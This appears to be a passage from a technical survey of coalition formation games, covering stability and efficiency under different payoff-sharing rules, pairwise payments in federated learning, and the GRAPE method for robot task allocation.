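A simpler system with only two ranks, junior and senior, cannot guarantee an optimal result. Hoefer and Jiamjitrak give seniors x times the weight of juniors and construct some games of pairs in which the price of stability is at least 4/(x + 1) and others in which it is at least 2 − 4/(x + 3). Raising x lowers the first bound and raises the second. The two are equal at about 1.24 when x is about 2.24, so no choice of x can guarantee a price of stability below that.

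Separate shares can also make the optimum stable in games where no weights can. Suppose four workers produce 400 together and any trio produces 301. Under any weights, the three workers with the smallest weights get at most 300 of the 400, but they can produce 301 on their own, so all three gain by leaving. A stable partition still exists under any weights, but it contains a trio instead of the group of four.

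### Equal rules and equal pay

Both measures of inequality take into account projects that never happen, so they can be a poor guide to what people are actually paid. Here are several ways of dividing value among the four workers:

| Rule | Pay of workers 1, 2, 3, 4 at the optimum | What workers 2 and 3 would get as a pair | Is the optimum core stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 400, 400 | No |
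| Separate shares, chosen by hand | 192, 308, 250, 250 | 307, 493 | Yes |
| Separate shares, from the algorithm with α = 25% | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 200, 600 | Yes |
| Weights 1, 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 229, 571 | Yes |
| Weights 1, 1, 2.3, 1 | 250, 250, 348, 152 | 242, 558 | Yes |

By Hoefer and Wagner's measure, the shares chosen by hand are much more equal than the algorithm's, with a smallest share of 38% instead of 25%. But worker 1 earns only 192 under them, while everyone earns 250 under the algorithm's. A weight ratio of 2.3 also looks more equal than 2.5, but it gives worker 4 less than half as much as worker 3. With 20 people in pairs, weights between 1 and 19 can leave someone with 5% of their project, while weights that differ by a factor of thousands can give both members of every pair an equal share.

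If fairness means equal pay for the work people actually do, the four workers can have both fairness and efficiency, because the threat of a bad split in the pair 2-3 is enough to keep the optimum stable. But that threat is unfair if any group that works together should share the proceeds fairly, since worker 2 would be just as essential to the pair as worker 3 and would get only a quarter of its value.

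Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, reach a more negative result for credit rules that also account for other ways people could have produced the same work. They generalise the Shapley value to such cases and show that basic fairness axioms are incompatible with giving creators an incentive to maximise total welfare. Fair credit can even make the worst outcome the only one creators have an incentive to choose.

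The threat works only if people cannot make side deals. Under the shares chosen by hand, worker 3 could promise to pass 100 of the 493 on to worker 2. In a pair, worker 2 would then get 407 and worker 3 would get 393, compared with 308 and 250 at the optimum. With side deals, the optimum would stay stable only if workers 2 and 3 together got at least the 800 they can produce, leaving at most 200 for workers 1 and 4. *Computing Stable Coalitions* (2015) makes the related objection that models with fixed sharing rules ignore agents' bargaining power.

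For this reason, designed shares work better for credit than for money. A scientist can't easily transfer reputation to a co-author, but a firm can make secret payments.

A community that cannot change how people share credit may be able to change how much credit a project earns. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) describes Kleinberg and Oren's finding that research communities may have to over-reward their most important problems to ensure that someone solves them in equilibrium.

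### Knowing a good partition in advance

Both algorithms need an optimal partition as an input. A designer who has one could often just assign people to it, but many designers lack that authority. For example, a university can decide how to count joint papers in promotions, but it can't easily choose its researchers' co-authors. Unlike an assignment, designed shares also make people want to stay in the partition.

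Finding the optimum can also be difficult. A computer can do it quickly for pairs, but the problem is NP-hard for projects of three or more people, even when the designer has a complete list of projects and values. Computer scientists call this problem weighted k-set packing, and it also arises when hospitals arrange kidney exchanges among groups of patients and donors.

An approximately optimal partition is enough to start with. Both proofs use the input's optimality only to compare the result with the optimum at the end. If the optimal total is ρ times the starting partition's total, the bounds on the price of stability and the price of anarchy are multiplied by ρ. With separate shares, for example, the price of stability is at most ρ × max{1, k²α}.

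The designer still needs a reasonably good partition for this to be worthwhile. The simplest way to find one is to pick the most valuable project, discard everything that overlaps it, and repeat. This guarantees only ρ = k, so the final bound is no better than that of equal splitting, which doesn't require the designer to know anything.

For projects of up to three people, *A (3/2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing* (Wang, Yu and Yu, 2026) improves ρ to as close to 1.5 as desired, though the running time rises steeply as ρ approaches 1.5. Combined with a minimum share of one ninth, this gives a price of stability of about 1.5, compared with 3 under equal splitting.

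For large k, *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (Taziki and Zenklusen, 2026) reduces ρ to about 0.42k plus a logarithmic term. The paper also cites results showing that, under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm can avoid a ρ that grows in proportion to k. A designer with limited computing power therefore cannot guarantee a nearly optimal total for large teams with this method, however unequal the shares.

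Even a designer who knows the optimum may be unable to find the most equal shares that make it stable. Hoefer and Wagner show that finding these shares is NP-hard when projects have three or more members. They prove it by building a game from a logic puzzle in which one must set variables to true or false so that every clause holds.

Each optimal project in this game is worth 1 and has three members, two of whom stand for a variable being true and being false. Each clause becomes a rival project worth 1.5. The minimum share is 2/7 of a project's value, so a rival gives each member at least 3/7. An optimal project can give only one member that much, because the other two must get at least 2/7 each, so the designer has to choose between "true" and "false" for each variable. The optimum is stable only if every rival includes at least one member who gets 3/7 from their optimal project, which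 means that the choices satisfy every clause.

In two-sided markets, by contrast, Hoefer and Wagner's algorithm quickly finds the most equal shares that keep a given matching stable.

Choosing the most equal weights is hard even for pairs. Hoefer and Jiamjitrak show this with a version of their example in which only some central people can work with each other. Two central people who can work together must have weights that differ by about 2, while two who can't may have the same weight. Keeping the ratio of weights small is therefore the same problem as colouring the nodes of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked nodes match. No fast algorithm can come close to the smallest ratio in general, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

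Despite these hardness results, a designer can still use the two algorithms, which run quickly given the list of projects and a starting partition. But the list can be very long, since 20 people can form more than a million groups. The designer also needs the true value of each project, which its members may have reasons to misreport.

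## Pairwise payments under a budget

Dividing the payoff separately for every possible project takes a huge number of decisions. A designer needs far fewer if payoffs depend only on pairs, since 20 agents form 190 pairs. Pairwise payoffs also guarantee that a Nash stable partition exists when the two partners in each pair receive the same amount.

### One number for each pair

Suppose every pair of agents i and j has a pair value p_ij, which may be negative. Both agents receive p_ij whenever they are in the same coalition, so agent i's payoff is

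u_i(S) = sum of p_ij over all other members j of S.

A lone agent gets 0. These preferences are symmetric and additively separable. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) represents such a game as a network with a number on each link. If no number is negative, a single coalition of everyone is Nash stable. If all the numbers are negative, everyone stays alone. The game is therefore interesting only when some numbers are positive and others are negative.

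Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that these games always have a Nash stable partition. The potential Φ is the sum of the pair values inside all coalitions, with each pair counted once. When agent i leaves coalition S for coalition T, only the pairs that include i change, so

Φ(after) − Φ(before) = [sum of p_ij over j in T] − [sum of p_ij over the other members j of S].

This equals agent i's gain, so Φ is an exact potential. The same argument extends from pairs to larger sets in Suksompong's police teams.

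The proof needs symmetry. The agent who flees and the agent who follows also have additively separable preferences, but their values for each other are −1 and 1, so one of them always wants to move.

If members can refuse entry, their decisions depend only on the signs of the pair values. A newcomer i changes member j's payoff by p_ij, so everyone accepts the newcomer exactly when none of its pair values with them is negative. Gairing and Savani also study milder rules. One lets an agent join if a majority of the members it affects want it to. Another lets an agent join if its pair values with the members add up to at least zero. Moves still end under both rules, because every permitted move benefits the mover and so raises Φ. The second rule hardly restricts anyone, because the sum is also the newcomer's own payoff, and an agent facing a negative sum would do better alone.

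### More coalitions than pairs

If each coalition's payoffs add up to exactly what the coalition produces, total value is 2Φ and the optimum is Nash stable, as *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* (2019) notes. But this requires each coalition's value to be a sum over its pairs. Then p_ij is half of what the pair contributes, and the sum of a member's pairwise payments is its Shapley value. *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014) points out that the Shapley value is then quick to compute. For a member of a coalition of 20, it is the sum of 19 numbers.

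In few real problems, each coalition's value equals the sum of its pair values, as Hasan, Gorce and Altman (2014) explain in *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*. With three agents, the three two-agent coalitions fix all the pair values, so nothing is left to adjust if the trio produces more or less than their sum. With ten agents, 45 pair values would have to add up to the right total for each of the 1,013 coalitions of two or more.

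Hasan and colleagues therefore let payoffs add up to *at most* the coalition's value. Each agent gets what it would produce alone, plus its pair values with the other members. Twice the sum of all pair values in a coalition may not exceed the coalition's gain, which is its value minus what its members would produce separately. A linear program finds the pair values that meet this condition and have the highest sum.

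The paper proves that suitable pair values always exist. That is a weak result by itself, because a designer can always meet the condition by making every pair value so negative that everyone works alone. The linear program does better on one of the paper's own examples, in which agent 1 works well with any one partner and the other three work badly with each other. These are the gains, multiplied by 100:

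| Coalition | Gain |
|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 86, 90, 87 |
| {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} | −122, −125, −121 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} | 27, 24, 28 |
| {2,3,4} | −184 |
| {1,2,3,4} | −35 |

If coalitions split their gains equally, no partition is Nash stable. When agents 1 and 3 are together, agent 2 joins them to get a third of 27. Agent 1's share falls from 45 to 9, so it leaves to form a pair with agent 4, where it gets 43.5. Agents 2 and 3 then separate, and one of them joins agent 1 again.

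The linear program sets the value of each pair that includes agent 1 at 37.25 and the values of the other three pairs at −61, −62.5 and −60.5. Agent 2 would get 37.25 − 61 = −23.75 by joining agents 1 and 3, so it does not join them. Agent 1 gets the same from any partner, so it has no reason to switch. The total gain is therefore 86, 87 or the optimal 90, depending on which partner agent 1 meets first.

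### A coordinator who keeps the rest

Hasan applies pairwise payments to federated learning, where a coordinator combines the data owners' models. In an earlier version of this work, *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning* (2021), Hasan had all the data owners contribute to one shared model and assumed that merging two groups would lower their average error. In the 2026 paper, each coalition trains its own model, and merging coalitions can make the models worse.

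The value v(S) of a coalition S is the benefit of its model minus the coordinator's operating costs and the members' own costs. Suppose a pair's model brings in 100, running it costs the coordinator 20, and taking part costs the two members 15 and 25. Then v(S) is 40. If the pair value, the amount each member has left after costs, is 15, the coordinator pays the members 30 and 40 and keeps the remaining 10.

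An agent alone gets only its costs back, for a payoff of 0, and the coordinator keeps whatever it produces. The payments are budget feasible if, for every coalition S,

2 × (sum of p_ij over all pairs in S) ≤ v(S).

Let R be the total amount that the coordinator keeps in a partition. The agents together receive 2Φ, so

total value = 2Φ + R.

This equation limits how far the best stable partition can fall short of the optimum. Let O be an optimal partition, and let A be a partition that maximizes Φ. A is therefore Nash stable.

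1. The optimal total is 2Φ(O) + R(O).
2. Φ(A) is at least Φ(O), so the optimal total is at most 2Φ(A) + R(O).
3. The budget ensures that R(A) is not negative, so 2Φ(A) is at most the total value of A.

The total value of A is therefore at least the optimal total minus R(O), so the best stable partition loses at most what the coordinator would keep at the optimum. This bound doesn't depend on what the coordinator would keep in other partitions, so the coordinator can underpay coalitions that should not form. The result doesn't provide a way to reach A, and finding a partition that maximizes Φ is computationally hard in general.

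### Pair values for the four workers

In the four-worker example, these pair values satisfy the budget:

| Pair | Pair value | Both workers' payoffs together | What the pair produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 3-4 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 2-3 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| 1-3 | −700 | −1,400 | −2 |
| 2-4 | −700 | −1,400 | −2 |
| 1-4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The pairs 1-3 and 2-4 lose only 2 each, but they need a large penalty because of the trios. Workers 1, 2 and 3 together produce −3, while the pair values of 1-2 and 2-3 alone would give them 2 × 650 = 1,300. A pair value of −700 for 1-3 brings the trio's total payoff down to −100. Any value above −651.5 for that pair would break the budget.

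At the optimum, {1,2}, {3,4}, the coordinator keeps nothing and Φ reaches its highest possible value, 500, so the partition is Nash stable and the price of stability is 1. The partition {2,3}, {1}, {4}, where Φ is 400, is also Nash stable. Worker 2 gets 400 in it and would get 250 with worker 1, while worker 1 would get 250 − 700 = −450 by joining workers 2 and 3. The price of anarchy is 1.25, the same as under equal splitting.

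The designer can remove the poor partition by paying the pair 2-3 less than it produces. If each worker in the pair receives 249 instead of 400, worker 2 prefers worker 1 and worker 3 prefers worker 4. The optimum is then the only Nash stable partition, and it is also core stable. A budget-balanced rule could not reduce both workers' payoffs this way, because their shares would have to add up to 800.

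Choosing 249 requires knowing which pair to discourage. The linear program of Hasan and colleagues gets the same result using only the coalition values. The sum of the pair values is highest when the payoffs in every trio add up to exactly −3. That forces 2-3 and 1-4 to have the same pair value, which can't be above −1 because workers 1 and 4 produce nothing useful together. Only 1-2 and 3-4 get positive pair values, so the optimal partition is the only Nash stable one.

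This success is partly luck, because the program maximizes the sum of pair values rather than total value. If workers 1 and 4 could produce 100 together, the partition {1,2}, {3,4} would still be optimal. But the program would have other solutions with the same objective value, and under some of them the only Nash stable partition would be {2,3}, {1,4}, with a total value of 900.

### When the coordinator keeps a large share

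If the coordinator would keep a fraction δ of the total value at the optimum, and δ is below 1, the best stable partition achieves at least 1 − δ of the optimal total. The price of stability is then at most

1/(1 − δ).

Keeping a tenth limits it to 1.11, and keeping half limits it to 2. Hasan shows with three agents that this bound cannot be improved. With δ = 0.4 and an optimal total of 100, his example looks like this:

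| Coalition | Value | Members' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 or agent 2 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 alone | 40 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 60 | 30 each |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 2 | 1 each |
| {1,2,3} | 64 | 31, 31 and 2 |

The optimum is {1,2}, {3}, where the coordinator keeps the 40 that agent 3 produces. Agent 3 gets nothing alone but would get 2 by joining the others, who would also gain 1 each. The only Nash stable partition therefore puts all three together, which reduces the total to 64. The price of stability is 1.56, and it approaches the bound of 1.67 as agent 3's pair values shrink towards zero.

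Agent 3 gives up a productive job for almost nothing because the coordinator takes everything it produces in that job. The budget of Hasan and colleagues prevents this by paying every agent its solo output in every coalition. Because this payment never varies, it doesn't affect preferences directly, but it leaves less money for pair values. Agent 3 would be due 40 even in the pair {1,3}, which produces only 2, so that pair value could be at most −19. Agent 3 would then stay alone, and the optimum would be stable. The same three-step proof applies under this stricter budget, with R including only what the coordinator keeps after paying everyone's solo output.

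The stricter budget can also make an efficient coalition unstable. Suppose three agents produce 10 each alone, nothing in pairs and 100 as a trio. The stricter budget forces every pair value down to −10 or less, so the trio breaks up. Hasan's budget allows pair values of 0, so the trio is at least stable once it has formed.

But even under Hasan's budget, pairwise payments cannot give these agents a reason to form the trio. A pair produces nothing, so any positive pair value would exceed its budget. For the same reason, three workers who can produce 900 only as a trio would get at most 0 each, and the coordinator would keep all 900. Pairwise payments are therefore poorly suited to teams that need three or more members to produce anything.

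Budget feasibility alone does not guarantee any level of efficiency, because it sets no minimum on what agents receive. In Hasan's two-agent example, each agent produces 0.5 alone, and the two could produce any larger amount together, say 1,000. A pair value of −1 gives the two agents a total of −2, which is within the budget of 1,000. The agents then stay apart, so the only Nash stable partition produces a total of 1.

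Hasan also gives a condition that designers can check without knowing the optimum. If the coordinator keeps at most a fraction δ of every coalition's value, the bound of 1/(1 − δ) holds. But the coordinator keeps everything a lone agent produces, so the condition can hold only if nobody produces anything alone. The three-agent example violates it, and Hasan leaves open whether the condition allows a better guarantee.

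All these bounds concern the best stable partition. With the two pairs that dislike each other, the pair values balance the budget exactly in every coalition, but the group of four can still be stable while having almost no value.

### Checking the budget

The designer has to check one inequality for every possible coalition, which means 1,023 inequalities for ten agents. Hasan lets the designer set a lower and an upper limit for each pair value, so that the payments reflect how compatible the agents are. Budget-feasible pair values exist within these limits exactly when the lower limits are budget feasible. The designer can therefore test the lower limits instead of searching for suitable pair values, but still has to check every coalition.

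If the amount the coordinator keeps is a submodular function of the coalition, a standard algorithm can check the budget without trying every coalition. It finds the coalition in which the coordinator keeps the least, and the budget holds if that amount is not negative. Hasan shows that this method works whenever v is submodular and no pair value is negative. He considers these conditions plausible when the owners' data are largely redundant, but not when a newcomer supplies categories of data that the others lack.

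However, if v is submodular, having everyone work alone is already optimal, so positive pair values could only draw agents into coalitions that don't raise the total. The shortcut is useful mainly when v is not submodular but the amount the coordinator keeps is, for example because the pair values account for most of what agents gain by working together.

### An experiment with image classifiers

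Hasan tested the payments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. He registered the plan in advance and excluded an earlier pilot on another dataset from the results. There were five test cases, or seeds, each with four participants. Each participant had 800 to 3,200 images, and their mixes of categories were very different. Participants' updates reached the coordinator with probabilities between 60% and 95%. Every coalition trained a small neural network for 20 rounds.

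Four participants can form 15 coalitions. Hasan trained each coalition 25 times per seed, for a total of 1,875 training runs. He used five of the 25 runs to set the payments and the other 20 as an independent and more accurate check. There are also only 15 possible partitions, so he could find the optimum and every stable partition by checking them all.

In the main setting, a coalition earned 10 units per member for each unit of accuracy above the 10% that random guessing would achieve. A pair with 50% accuracy, for instance, earned 10 × 2 × 0.4 = 8, from which Hasan subtracted computing and communication costs. The main version of the payments based pair values on how much each pair's accuracy improved when its members trained together. These were the average total values:

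| Method | Seeds | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 5 | 20.72 |
| Pairwise payments | 5 | 20.72 |
| Everyone trains alone | 5 | 20.12 |
| IFCA, with the models it trained | 5 | 18.23 |
| IFCA's groups, valued like the other coalitions | 5 | 17.32 |
| Everyone trains together | 5 | 15.26 |
| Equal splitting, best stable partition | 2 | 21.14 |

IFCA alternates between sorting participants into groups and training a model for each group. The result for equal splitting covers only the two seeds on which that rule had a stable partition, so it is not comparable with the others.

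Under pairwise payments, the optimum was the only Nash stable partition on each of the five seeds, and participants reached it from all nine combinations of starting partition and move order that Hasan tried. They needed at most four moves, and 1.53 on average. Under equal splitting, three of the seeds had no Nash stable partition, and on those seeds participants moved in cycles from every starting point he tested.

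These were easy cases, though. On three of the five seeds, the optimum was for everyone to train alone, so the payments only had to discourage cooperation. On the other two, the optimum was one pair and two participants training alone. The payments' 3% advantage over everyone training alone comes entirely from those two seeds.

The theoretical bound also does little to explain this success. When everyone is alone, the coordinator keeps everything, so δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. On the two seeds with a productive pair, δ was 0.921 and 0.964, which gives upper bounds of about 13 and 28 on the price of stability. The actual value was 1.

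Hasan attributes the advantage over equal splitting to the symmetric pairwise structure. But the two rules also treat lone participants differently. Equal splitting can reward a weak participant for joining a strong one even if they produce less together than apart. Dividing only the gain over working alone removes this incentive. On the three seeds where training alone was optimal, no coalition had a positive gain, so an equal split of gains would also have made the optimum Nash stable. The experiment did not compare pairwise payments with that rule, which would have been a harder test.

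### Lower earnings and larger payments

The payments did worse in a second setting, where accuracy earned 2 units instead of 10 while costs stayed the same. Hasan excluded two seeds because one participant would have produced less than its own costs even when alone. On the other three seeds, the price of stability was 1.291, 1.225 and 1.038, so even the best stable partition lost up to 22.5% of the optimal total.

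In these three cases, δ was between 1.243 and 2.317. At the optimum, the coordinator would have kept more than the total value, so the participants' payoffs would have added up to less than zero. At least one participant would have preferred to be alone, so the optimum could not be stable.

Raising payments might seem the obvious remedy, since the guarantee improves as the coordinator keeps less. Hasan tested this in the main setting by multiplying the upper limits on positive pair values by 50. For the two seeds with a productive pair, the results were:

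| Seed | δ, normal limits | δ, higher limits | Price of stability, normal limits | Price of stability, higher limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.921 | 0.517 | 1.000 | 1.183 |
| 205 | 0.964 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On seed 201, the bound on the price of stability improved from about 13 to about 2, but the actual price of stability got worse because the larger payments moved the stable partition away from the optimum. A smaller δ only rules out very large losses, so a designer who picks pair values by minimizing δ may get a less efficient partition.

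On both seeds, the larger payments also used up the productive pair's whole budget, as estimated from five training runs, which left no margin for error. Based on the 20 independent runs, the coordinator would have overspent by about 1 unit each time. By the same check, the normal payments never exceeded the budget in the main setting.

Across the combinations of earnings, costs and payment methods that Hasan tried, 92 cases satisfied the basic requirements. The price of stability never exceeded 1.291 in these cases, and it was well below the theoretical limit whenever δ was below 1.

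### Errors in the pair values

A designer who estimates pair values from data can get their signs wrong. If a harmful pair appears to have a positive value, its members will want to be together. Hasan compared two kinds of estimate with the results of the 20 independent runs. One measures how much accuracy improves when a pair trains together, and the other compares the directions in which the participants' data push the model during training.

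| Estimate | Correct signs | Harmful pairs that looked beneficial | Beneficial pairs that looked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain, from five runs | 27 of 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Training directions | 18 of 30 | 12 | 0 |

All the errors made cooperation look better than it was. In this experiment, overestimating the benefit of cooperation is more dangerous than underestimating it, because most of the gain over a single shared model came from keeping participants apart.

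The coalition values were also uncertain, so Hasan resampled the training results 200 times to see whether the same partition would still be optimal. In the main setting it was optimal in 69% to 100% of the usable resamples, depending on the seed, and the price of stability stayed at or below 1.0224 in at least 95% of them. In the low-earnings setting the same partition was optimal in only 29.5% to 55%. The loss of up to 22.5% is therefore exact for the estimated values, but which partition was really best is much less certain.

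### Valuing every coalition

The experiment was small because Hasan had to run training for every possible coalition to learn its value. With four participants, training took about two hours per seed, or 19 seconds per run. At the same speed and with 25 runs per coalition, ten participants would take more than five days and 20 would take over 15 years. These estimates are probably too low, since larger coalitions have more data to process. The results also cover only one dataset and one degree of difference between participants' data, so they provide little evidence about larger systems.

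Using the payments is much easier than designing them. Once the coordinator publishes the current coalitions and tells each participant its pair values, a participant can compare its options just by adding up a few numbers.

Hasan suggests that a larger system would need a simplified model of coalition values or a limit on which coalitions can form. One simplified model treats each coalition's value as a sum over its pairs. *Learning Cooperative Games* (2015) shows that if this model is accurate, a designer can learn the pair contributions from a sample of coalitions by solving a system of linear equations. With 20 agents there are 190 unknowns, and the number of samples required grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

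A pairwise model could be badly wrong, however, if three or more agents affect each other in ways that don't show up in pairs. Someone who had seen only pairs of the four workers would predict that workers 1, 2 and 3 produce 500 + 800 − 2 = 1,298 together, but they produce −3. Pair values based on that prediction would be 250, 400 and −1, and the coordinator would owe the trio 1,298. Worker 1 would also want to join the pair 2-3, to get 249 instead of nothing, and worker 2 would welcome the extra 250. Worker 3 would lose 1, but the trio would still form unless worker 3 had a right of refusal.

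## Preferences for smaller teams in task allocation

Pairwise payoffs require a number for every pair of agents, and a swarm of 320 robots has 51,040 pairs. If the robots are interchangeable, a designer can let payoffs depend on how many robots are in a team and not on which ones. Jang and colleagues take this approach in GRAPE ("group agent partitioning and placing event"), a method for robots to divide themselves among tasks.

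Each robot chooses one task or stays idle. Its payoff u_i(t, p) depends on the task t and the number p of robots doing it, including itself. An idle robot gets 0. Robots can value the same task differently, for instance because some are closer to it, but a robot's payoff doesn't depend on which robots are its teammates.

### Single-peaked at one

GRAPE requires preferences to be "single-peaked-at-one", which means that a robot never prefers a larger team to a smaller one on the same task:

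u_i(t, p) ≥ u_i(t, q) whenever p < q.

A robot can still prefer a crowded task to an empty one. If it would get 6 as the third robot on task A and 3 as the only robot on task B, it joins A.

Robots prefer smaller teams when they split a task's reward equally and each additional robot adds less to the reward than the one before. If one robot earns 10 from a task, two earn 16 and three earn 18, each robot's share falls from 10 to 8 to 6.

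These preferences guarantee a Nash stable partition. To see why, suppose the robots are already in one when a new robot arrives and joins the task it most prefers. Only that task's team has grown, so only its members might now prefer to leave. If one does leave, the team returns to its old size and the remaining members no longer prefer to leave. The robot that left joins the task it most prefers among the others, where its arrival may cause another robot to leave.

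At every point, exactly one team is one robot larger than it was before the newcomer arrived. A robot that has moved will therefore not want to move again. When it chose its new task, its new team became one larger than before the newcomer arrived, and any other team would also have been at least one larger if the robot had been in it. Later moves can't make its own team larger than that, or reduce the size that another team would have with the robot in it. Each robot moves at most once, so a newcomer that brings the number of robots to n causes at most n moves, including its own.

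If a designer starts with one robot and adds the others one at a time, the robots reach a Nash stable partition after at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves, or 51,360 for 320 robots.

### When all the robots can move from the start

Jang and colleagues also apply this limit to robots that move in a random order, but the proof covers only robots that join one at a time. In *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, Ackermann and Röglin (2008) show that agents who always make their best move can cycle in the same kind of game.

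Three robots and three tasks are enough for this. Robot 1's first choice is task A and its second is B. Robot 2's choices are B and then C, and robot 3's are C and then A. Each robot gets 4 alone on its first choice, 3 alone on its second, 2 if it shares its second with one other robot, and 1 if it shares its first. Anything else gives it 0. These preferences are single-peaked-at-one, but the robots can move as follows:

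| Move | Mover's payoff | Robots on A | Robots on B | Robots on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 3 | 2 | – |
| Robot 1 moves to B | 1 → 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | – |
| Robot 3 moves to C | 3 → 4 | – | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Robot 2 moves to C | 1 → 2 | – | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Robot 1 moves to A | 3 → 4 | 1 | – | 2, 3 |
| Robot 3 moves to A | 1 → 2 | 1, 3 | – | 2 |
| Robot 2 moves to B | 3 → 4 | 1, 3 | 2 | – |

The robots are then back where they started, although a stable partition exists in which each has its first choice to itself. Ackermann and Röglin credit Igal Milchtaich with proving that, from any starting point, some short sequence of best moves leads to a stable outcome. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, the agents will therefore eventually reach a stable outcome. But Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that in some games the expected number of moves grows faster than any polynomial in the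 size of the game.

This cycle is possible because sharing a task lowers some robots' payoffs more than others'. On task A, robot 1 loses 3 by sharing and robot 3 loses only 1. Robots that split a reward equally and differ only in their travel costs cannot cycle, because their payoffs have an exact potential. Robot i's payoff is f_t(p) − c_i(t), where f_t(p) is its share of the reward when p robots do task t, and c_i(t) is its travel cost. The potential is the sum of f_t(1) + … + f_t(p) over all tasks, minus the robots' total travel cost. The robots in Jang and colleagues' simulations have payoffs of this form.

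Robots running GRAPE decide who moves next without a central computer. Each robot keeps its own copy of the current partition, a count of the changes made to that copy, and a random number. If it would gain by moving, it changes its copy, adds one to the count and draws a new random number. It then sends all three to its neighbours. A robot that receives a copy with a higher count, or with the same count and a higher random number, adopts that copy and checks again whether it would gain by moving. One copy eventually replaces all the others, as if the robots had taken turns in a random order. Each robot needs to know only its own payoffs and which robots have chosen which tasks.

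### Guarantees of efficiency

Jang and colleagues measure efficiency by the sum of the robots' payoffs, which equals total value, net of costs, when each team shares its entire reward. They prove that any Nash stable partition achieves at least half of the optimum if preferences are single-peaked-at-one and a team's total payoff never falls when a robot joins it. The proof compares a stable partition with an optimal one:

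1. Leave every robot on its current task, and add a copy of each robot to its task in the optimal partition if it isn't already there. Every task now has at least its optimal team. Extra robots never lower a team's total payoff, so the enlarged teams together get at least the optimal total.
2. The original robots get no more than before, because their teams have not shrunk.
3. Each copy gets no more than the original would get by joining that task's current team alone. Because the partition is stable, that is no more than the original gets now.
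4. The originals and the copies therefore each get at most the stable total, so the optimum is at most twice the stable total.

The guarantee cannot be much better than half, since the earlier crowding example meets both conditions and comes arbitrarily close to it.

The condition on team totals is essential. Jang and colleagues consider tasks whose reward peaks at a certain team size. In one of their examples, p robots together earn 4p × e^(1 − p/15), which peaks at 60 for 15 robots. Suppose there are 100 robots, no travel costs and no other tasks. A robot always gets a positive share by joining, so all 100 join and the total reward drops to 1.4. The optimal allocation assigns 15 robots to the task and leaves the other 85 idle.

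For such cases, Jang and colleagues give a bound that a designer can calculate once the robots have settled. If J is the total payoff in the stable partition, the partition achieves at least J/(J + λ) of the optimum, where

λ = sum over tasks t of the largest value of p × [u_i(t, p) − u_i(t, p_t)].

The largest value is taken over all robots i and team sizes p, and p_t is the size of the task's current team, including robot i. The bracket is how much better off a robot would be in a team of p than in the current team. Because the partition is stable, every robot already gets at least what it would get by joining its optimal task now. The optimum can therefore exceed J only through these differences, which add up to at most λ. For the 100 robots on one task, λ is 59.8 and the bound is 2.26%, compared with the 2.31% the robots achieve.

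### Dummy utilities for minimum crews

Some tasks produce nothing until a minimum number of robots work on them. A robot's preferences are then not single-peaked-at-one, because it would rather join four others on a task that needs five robots than work on it alone. Jang and colleagues solve this by giving robots false payoffs, which they call dummy utilities, for all team sizes up to that minimum.

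Dummy utilities must not increase with team size, and they must make every robot prefer a place in any task's minimum crew to being an extra robot on any task. If there are enough robots to fill all the minimum crews, every Nash stable partition fills them. If a crew were still short, some robot would be idle or extra on another task, and it would gain by joining the short crew.

Jang and colleagues give an example with 100 robots and three tasks. Only task 3 has a minimum team size, which is five, and the other two tasks have far higher rewards. The designer makes each of the first five places on task 3 worth slightly more to a robot than the best place on any other task. Five robots take these places, and the other 95 split between tasks 1 and 2.

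Dummy utilities can also bring together the three workers who produce 900 as a trio and nothing otherwise, because each has a reason to go to the task even if nobody else is there yet. A firm, however, would have to pay people to wait for their colleagues.

The false payoffs weaken the guarantee of efficiency, however. If J is the robots' real total payoff and δ is the amount by which their dummy payoffs overstate it, the stable partition achieves at least

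[J/(J + λ)] × [J/(J + δ)]

of the optimum, with λ now calculated from the dummy payoffs. Suppose that in the 100-robot example, the best place on task 1 or 2 is worth 100, so the designer sets the dummy payoff at 101. If robots on task 3 really get 2 each, δ is 5 × 99 = 495. Task 3 also adds at least 495 to λ, because a robot outside the crew would get 101 in a team of five but only 2 as the sixth member. If J is 1,000, the guarantee is at most 45%.

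Jang and colleagues also give a version, ½ × J/(J + δ), that requires a team's total dummy payoff never to fall when a robot joins. This condition doesn't hold here, because the total for task 3 falls from 505 to about 12 when a sixth robot joins.

Dummy utilities can fail completely when there are too few robots. Suppose six robots face two tasks that each need five robots. They could complete one task, but they can settle into two teams of three and complete neither. Since dummy utilities cannot rise with team size, a robot has no reason to join the team that is closest to complete.

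### Simulations

In Jang and colleagues' simulations, robots split each task's reward equally, and each robot subtracts its own travel cost from its share. In some simulations the reward peaks at a certain team size, and in others each extra robot adds less to the reward. The guarantee of one half doesn't necessarily apply to either type, because the reward can fall once a team grows past the peak, and with diminishing rewards a newcomer's travel cost can exceed what it adds.

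With 12 robots and three tasks, Jang and colleagues found the optimum by checking every assignment in 100 random cases of each type. GRAPE was close to optimal in almost all of them. With 80 to 320 robots and up to 20 tasks, checking every assignment was impossible, so they calculated the lower bound on efficiency, J/(J + λ). On average, it stayed above 60 to 70%. The true efficiency was probably higher, but these tests don't show by how much.

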